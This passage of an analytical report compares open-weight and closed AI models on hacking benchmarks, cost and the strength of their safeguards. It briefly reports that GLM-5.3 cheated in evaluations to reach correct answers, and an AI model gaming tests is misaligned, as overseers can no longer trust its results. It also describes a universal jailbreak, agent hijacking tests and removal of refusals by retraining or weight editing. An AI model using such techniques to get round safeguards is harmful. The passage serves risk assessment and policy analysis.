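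Kimi K3.1 Pro came unusually close to the best closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary from DoNews, Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. This repeats the sawtooth pattern, in which the gap widens for months and then narrows in a day.

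Both measures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The general lag may also be a poor guide to hacking in this case, because Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### Browsing, tool use and long tasks

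Besides knowledge and coding skill, an agent needs to be able to use unfamiliar tools, look things up and keep working for hours. In August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published results for its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on several tests of these abilities. The table gives figures from the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, for that model and the best closed model in the same comparison.

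| Test | What the agent does | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified | Works with many software tools | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| AutomationBench | Automates workflows | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert questions and can look things up | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Does professional work | 1,769 | 1,743 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Completes command-line tasks lasting up to eight hours | 28.5 | 28.6 |
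| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Completes command-line tasks | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Completes harder command-line tasks | 28.3 | 34.6 |

On most of these tests, GLM-5.3 did about as well as closed models current that summer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, scored 76.5 on Toolathlon, slightly above every closed model in the comparison. By these measures, the lag of open-weight models in ordinary office work with tools was close to zero.

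Easy tests can hide the gap between open-weight and closed agents because all good models score near the top. On Terminal Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 and appeared only a little behind the leaders. On the harder version 3.0, it scored 4.6, while the best closed model scored 34.6. Its successor, GLM-5.3, closed most of that gap within two months.

Results on long software projects are similar. According to KrASIA, GLM-5.3 ranked second in August on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult engineering projects, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported a score of 65.7% for its new model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, up from about 56% for Kimi K3.

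Most of these tests give the agent a command line or structured tools, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would handle a website designed for people using a mouse. That skill matters more for fraud than for hacking. Closed models may also pull ahead again in this kind of work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain an advantage by training continuously on user feedback, which developers of downloaded models mostly never see.

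### AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight agents trail closed ones at hacking. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and on simulated networks.

The short tasks test individual skills, such as finding flaws in a program, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of them to allow comparison with older results. It rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt.

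At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit twenty times higher, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even when new.

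The headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines a shorter lag on separate skills with a longer one on whole attacks. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The institute treats results from its cyber ranges, which test whole attacks, as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But a longer lag on whole attacks is consistent with how small differences at each step add up over a long task. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before it stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model didn't know how to carry out the next step or had lost track of the long task.

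The security company Irregular describes the same weakness in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It put GLM-5.2's overall ability in the range of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found the model less reliable. In a set of long attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or the first break-in but never completed a scenario.

### The price of an attempt

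The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so it may have paid different prices.

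An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time. The lower price therefore makes open agents more attractive for attacks they can already manage, especially large numbers of simple ones, but helps much less with long attacks, where they trail closed agents most.

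### The joint test of Kimi K3

No open-weight model in AISI's comparison had matched the big jumps closed models made in April 2026. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly ran the first official test of a likely candidate, Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot published the weights.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent already knows about the flaw and has to exploit it. It earns more credit the further it gets, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash, to reading and changing memory, to running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack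 ability, study shows*, also reports this average and says the institutes did not name the American models.

The gap was wider at the highest level of success, which was running the agent's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An agent can earn a respectable score for partial progress without giving the attacker a working exploit.

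On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven runs out of ten.

That single success is important, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often Kimi K3 would repeat it. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the attacker would need two. On a real network, repeated attempts might also alert the defenders, which would make later attempts harder.

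The apparent lag depends on whether one counts first success or reliability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, completed the range in two of ten runs and was the second model to complete it. Kimi K3 completed it once, three months later. Measured by first success, the open-weight lag on this range had shrunk to about three months, but by then the best closed models were completing it most of the time.

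The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. They did not express the difference in months.

### GLM-5.3

Kimi K3's lead among open-weight models lasted about a month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights later. GLM-5.3's scores on three hacking benchmarks vary widely.

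| Benchmark | What the agent does | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finds flaws (% of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | Exploits flaws in V8 (average score) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | Builds exploits in six hours (of 869 tasks) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as any closed model in the comparison, but is much worse at exploiting them. If a closed agent refuses to search for flaws, a criminal can get the same help from GLM-5.3, so the refusal mostly inconveniences people who wanted to repair their software. Refusing to build a working exploit withholds more, because open agents succeed at this less than half as often. On ExploitGym the ratio of open to closed successes is 130 to 293, or 0.44. This is close to the ratio in the previous section's invented example, where open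 agents succeeded 4% of the time and closed ones 10%, although solving a benchmark task is not the same as carrying out a successful attack.

Sources disagree about which closed model scored the 83.8 and 78.0 in this table. Z.ai's model card labels the column Claude Fable 5 with a fallback, meaning that another model can take over. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes both scores to Claude Mythos 5. If eWeek is right, the scores reflect what the model can do without the fallback and are weak evidence of what an ordinary Fable 5 customer would get.

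Other testers confirmed the improvement. A CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out some successful multistage attacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had failed every long scenario. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations, so some of its correct answers may not reflect skill.

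Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic argue that GLM-5.3 gave open-weight models the ability to build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish without human help, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to show it. Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index that measures hacking. GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on that index, and its score matches those of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

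Both estimates may be right, because Fasano and colleagues date the first appearance of a kind of ability, while Barry dates a level of performance. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions that it turned published Firefox patches into working exploits. But it still fails to build many exploits that the best closed models can. A defender worried about any attacker having this ability should use the shorter lag. The longer one is more appropriate for estimating how many attacks succeed.

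### How much the scaffold contributes

Each of these scores measures a model running in a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold could raise a weaker model's score. If closed agents did well mainly because of their companies' scaffolds, an attacker with open weights might lack a comparable scaffold and be unable to download one.

Z.ai ran most of its tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scaffold works with a competitor's open-weight model, so Anthropic can't reserve its benefits for Claude. For DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Z.ai used mini-swe-agent, a free and deliberately simple scaffold. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 and the best closed model scored 72.7, a modest difference for such a simple set-up.

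Models perform very differently even when they use the same scaffold. *GLM-5.3* reports ExploitGym results for three models run in the same version of Claude Code with the same settings. In six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, Kimi K3 solved 70 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 26.

Speed explains part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3, however. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how quickly each model generates text in normal use, about 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 produces about as much text in two hours as Kimi K3 does in six. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, while Kimi K3 solved 36 in two hours and 70 in six. Roughly half of the two-hour gap therefore disappears when both models produce about the same amount of text. For an attacker who isn't in a hurry, or who can afford faster hardware, the gap would be smaller than in a timed test.

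Running one model in several scaffolds would show more directly how much a scaffold adds. It probably adds more on long tasks, where it can store notes, summarise earlier work and restart after a failure, than on tasks of a few steps. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of AISI's range. A better scaffold might have taken it further if it had lost track of the plan, but would have made little difference if it didn't know how to break into the next machine.

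### Whether safeguards slow the copying of hacking skill

The tests also raise the possibility that safeguards on closed models help keep open-weight models behind. Developers can train a model by distillation, which uses a stronger model's outputs as training data. For example, a developer can send a closed model thousands of programming questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them. If the closed model refuses to write exploits, the collected answers will contain very few of them.

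The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's strong general scores and weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did so, it could have copied general knowledge, programming and agent skills while Anthropic's classifiers blocked the most advanced hacking answers. The Decoder adds that the two institutes found the American models' full hacking ability only because they had switched the safeguards off.

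If this is true, safeguards are considerably more valuable, because they would make open agents weaker for everyone, including attackers who never tried a closed one. In the invented example, each extra month of lag prevents about 25 attacks among people who try the closed agent first, and it would also prevent some among people who start with an open agent.

The scores are at least consistent with the idea. Epoch AI's two indexes put the general lag at four months and the hacking lag at six to seven, though the general figure is an average from early in the year and would be six months under the stricter rule. The two lags are closer for GLM-5.2. It was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

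The release dates also cast some doubt on how much of Kimi K3's ability could have come from copying Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to add copied answers to the last stage of training, but it is not much time for copying to account for most of what a large model can do.

GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence against the idea, at least as a complete explanation. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Because a computer can check whether an exploit works, the developer can reward successful attempts without using any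 answers from Claude. This training raised GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 within about two months.

A similar debate followed in the autumn. DoNews describes two quiet months for Chinese models after Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation, which led some people to conclude that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly closed the general gap. Moonshot credits a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A two-month pause and one strong release don't show whether Chinese progress depended on copying, since companies release models irregularly and nobody outside Moonshot knows what went into the training data.

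Blocked outputs seem most likely to delay developers who don't set out to build a hacking model. Copying closed models' outputs cheaply gives their models programming skill, but only some of the hacking skill. A developer that wants the rest can build its own practice tasks, as Z.ai did. The safeguards may therefore add some months to the lag, but they can't determine its total length.

### Test conditions and real attacks

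The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. This suits the formula in the previous section, which uses the success rate of an attacker whom the safeguards fail to block. A closed model without safeguards gives an approximate upper limit on that rate. But ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, and for someone who can't get round them, an open agent with half the ability may already be the better tool for hacking.

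The open-weight models are probably more capable than the tests showed. AISI thinks its results are slightly too low because it made no special effort to get the best performance from these models. Attackers can also train the weights further on hacking tasks, which customers of a closed model ordinarily can't do. GLM-5.3's exploit scores doubled entirely because of further training on an existing base model. Z.ai has far more computing power than a criminal group, but a group that trained for only one kind of attack wouldn't need as much. So the lag between two published models may overstate how long defenders have.

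The ranges are also easier than most real networks. "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside, and its designers made sure that a path to the end exists. Nobody monitors the network, no defensive software interferes, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has given it initial access. Active defenders would lower every model's success rate. They might also widen the gap between models, since an agent that makes more mistakes is easier to notice, but results from these ranges don't show how large either effect would be.

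Hacking tests also don't measure other kinds of misuse, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its figures. Fraud and harassment depend more on writing, browsing and persistence than on rare technical skill. The close results on office work and tool use therefore suggest that open agents may have a much shorter lag, or none, for these crimes, though the tests don't measure them directly.

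The lag also depends on which open-weight model a person can run. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as being in the three-trillion-parameter class. Neither fits on a home graphics card, so anyone who runs an agent at home to keep it private has to use a smaller model, which trails closed agents by more than these tests measured.

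## Tests of how well safeguards hold on each side

The capability tests left out the closed models' system-level safeguards. If those safeguards fail as easily as the ones on an open-weight model, criminals have no reason to switch, and honest customers put up with refusals without any benefit. In the formula for attacks prevented, tests of closed agents help estimate b, the share of would-be misusers whom the safeguards block, and tests of open-weight models help estimate p_o, the success rate of people who switch.

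### Refusals and classifiers on closed agents

Tests of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, rather than answer harmful questions, date back to AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark. Developers now run their own versions. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tested the malicious use of agents that write code or operate a computer, and influence operations that an agent runs by itself.

OpenAI tests its models with forbidden hacking requests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. It also runs classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity instead of its text, and looks for abuse after the fact.

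A refusal rate differs from b because people can try again. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, and each failure gives OpenAI another reason to look at the account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including a wider range of dual-use requests (those useful to both attackers and defenders). An attacker who keeps trying may therefore be flagged and then refused more often.

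Completing an attack may also take an agent hundreds of steps, far more than getting one answer. OpenAI reports that, compared with its predecessor, Astra resists jailbreaks better over long runs too and responds more safely when someone asks it, as an agent, to help commit fraud or plan violence.

Anthropic's strictest safeguards are outside the model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When the safeguards catch a request, the customer may still get an answer from a weaker model. At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on some topics, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In the formula's terms, such a customer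 isn't fully blocked, but continues with a less capable closed agent that has its own safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers now let any customer search source code for flaws, but still block most of the risky dual-use work that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. This is consistent with the capability tests, in which GLM-5.3 found flaws as well as any closed model. For the work that is still restricted, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, so they also stop some harmless work. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

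Refusal training has had more mixed results at Anthropic. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests, so a more capable model doesn't automatically get better at refusing misuse.

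### The effort needed to defeat a closed safeguard

Those results all come from developers' own tests. AISI, an outside tester, examined the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests. According to Digital Watch, it produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in agent tasks with many turns. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says the jailbreak took expert testers six hours to develop. OpenAI then patched the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the patch worked.

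Six hours of expert work would stop most novices, who wouldn't know where to begin. A criminal group could easily do that much work, then share or sell the jailbreak. For anyone who had it, b would have been close to zero until OpenAI fixed the problem.

But the developer of a closed agent can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once, and attackers then have to start again. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against Astra to check that they no longer work, and has people inside and outside the company look for new ones. Attackers may also lose accounts while they search. GPT-5.5 is older than both models in OpenAI's comparison, so six hours is probably too low an estimate for Astra, although a refusal rate can't be converted into hours.

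### What GLM-5.2 blocked and allowed

In July 2026 CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two quite different results for hacking.

In one test, CAISI sent 30 written requests to GLM-5.2, asking for help with tasks such as planning an attack, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading security software. Much hacking work also has legitimate uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and it still refused most after CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on it. When a jailbreak did work, it tended to make the answer less detailed.

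In the other test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or was blocked, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. Similarly, refusals barely hindered AISI's testers when they used open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

This is probably because GLM-5.2 reacts more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work itself. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious aim. A competent attacker has no reason to state one. The 30 requests therefore mostly measure protection against naive users, while the ExploitBench tasks are closer to what a professional would ask for. A classifier that blocks a whole type of work, as some of Fable's do, can stop both groups, but it also stops defenders.

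GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker in biology. It answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI checked only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right.

The assessment also covered hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document so that someone else's agent follows them. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. Resistance to hijacking protects the agent's owner, including honest users who switch to an open agent, but it does not stop an owner who wants to commit a crime.

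### Why these results are a best case

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding classifiers, much as someone hosting it privately would. The American models in the safeguard tests had their classifiers switched on. But CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and didn't test any of the modified copies that have had their refusals removed. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

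An attacker using a closed agent can usually control only the prompt, so testing with prompts covers most of what they can try. With an open-weight model, prompts are only one option, and probably not the best one. If GLM-5.2 refuses a request, the attacker can run a copy that doesn't refuse instead of trying other prompts.

GLM-5.2's refusals still have some value when people use the original model through a hosting company. A novice refused by a closed agent may make the same openly malicious request to GLM-5.2 and be refused again. This lowers p_o for novices and makes the closed agent's safeguard more valuable, because fewer of the people it blocks find help elsewhere. The refusals have little effect on anyone who knows that modified copies exist.

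### How model size changes the effect of removing safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger intact safeguards can hide. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and their free software tests an open-weight model before and after removing its safeguards. It multiplies two measurements:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

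Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless but test knowledge that a dangerous project would need. The software takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets a result even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones, 516 of which concern hacking. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance with safeguards removed, minus the same product with safeguards intact.

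Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards both by further training and by changing the weights directly, without training. On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest, so the refusal training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

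The table shows what this implies if compliance goes from 5% to 95% at both sizes, which simplifies the actual results.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally harmless with the safeguards on, but the larger one is considerably more dangerous with them off because it contains more knowledge. Qwen 2.5 followed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the version it releases could therefore publish increasingly large models and see almost no change in its safety results.

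After Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models to remove their safeguards, the models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia, though larger models lost less. The method that requires no training left the quality of answers almost unchanged, so an attacker need not accept a worse model.

The measure has weaknesses. Random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so the smallest model's 55% overstates how useful it is. The questions also test knowledge, and an agent that can describe an attack may still fail to carry one out. Both model families date from 2024 and had fairly basic safeguards.

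Safeguards are harder to remove from very large models. The toolkit couldn't remove them from the 405-billion-parameter model on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, so Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code for it. Today's leading open-weight models are even larger, but once one team has modified a model, it can share the copy with everyone else.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

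Removing a model's refusals only reveals what it can already do, but an attacker could also train it to be better at causing harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could substantially retrain an existing model but couldn't build a similar one from scratch.

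Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

The biology version learned to use a web browser while it worked through specialist questions, including new ones about errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the best of the open-weight models. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

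The hacking version of gpt-oss trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles that require breaking into a program to find hidden text, but the training barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Browsing didn't help much either, as the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

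Most failures happened mainly because the agent wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

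They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what was already available, and that the marginal risk was small. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI's risk policy defines a High-capability model as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

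The comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave their own model extra training but lacked the capacity to do the same for every rival, and a determined attacker could have improved the open-weight rivals too. However, they used simple scaffolds and a fairly small set of training tasks, so a real attacker might have achieved more with gpt-oss than they did.

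Marginal risk can also be small when absolute risk is high. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on one biology test. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even "Critical" capability without any single release standing out.

### What has changed since the gpt-oss study

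The hacking half of that study is now badly out of date. Its closed baseline, o3, was well below High for hacking. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

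Open-weight models have improved too. No model in the 2025 study completed a simulated network without hints, but Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step range once in ten runs. Extra hacking training may also now achieve more than it did for gpt-oss, which gained little because it was weak at agent work in general. GLM-5.3 started from a stronger base, and further training brought its ExploitBench score to more than double its predecessor's.

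Testing a model before release by fine-tuning it for harmful uses is still useful, but few developers have copied the method. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with reported tests of this kind. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so the results show much less of what an attacker could do.

### Protections that have to survive retraining

Researchers have tried to design refusal training and "unlearning" (training that makes a model lose specific knowledge) so that later fine-tuning can't undo them. Papers that propose such defences often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only minutes and tens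 of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps. Collecting suitable training examples might be harder, but nobody knows by how much.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better in some fields. Casper and colleagues report that removing data on an entire area of science can leave a model with a lasting ignorance of it, while removing examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language, does not have a similar effect. But when OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect on its biology scores.

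Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous material has another weakness when the model is used as an agent, because an agent can look things up. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Such a model may be worse at finding the right document, as human beginners are, but the researchers knew of no direct test of this in large models.

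### The hacking data Moonshot removed

Moonshot provided a rare measurement of data removal in a leading open-weight model. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

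Moonshot then compared versions with and without the removal on its own unpublished test. The agent gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the program's source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target, with the usual protections switched on. The targets include Node.js and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Constantin reports the scores, including one for an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

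| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate at hacking, from 9.5% to 19%. But Moonshot's unfiltered version had scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version still scored 48 points higher, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement.

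Even that sixth is uncertain, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21, although a test with 42 or 63 tasks could produce them too. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is also easier than the public ones, since Kimi K3 solved a third of it but never achieved full control on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% doesn't mean it can exploit four-fifths of the flaws an attacker might choose.

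According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says the released model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the model scores slightly below DeepSeek's, but would have beaten it without the removal. By marginal-risk reasoning, the removal had a real effect because it kept a slightly better tool from becoming freely available.

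### Whether fine-tuning could restore the skill

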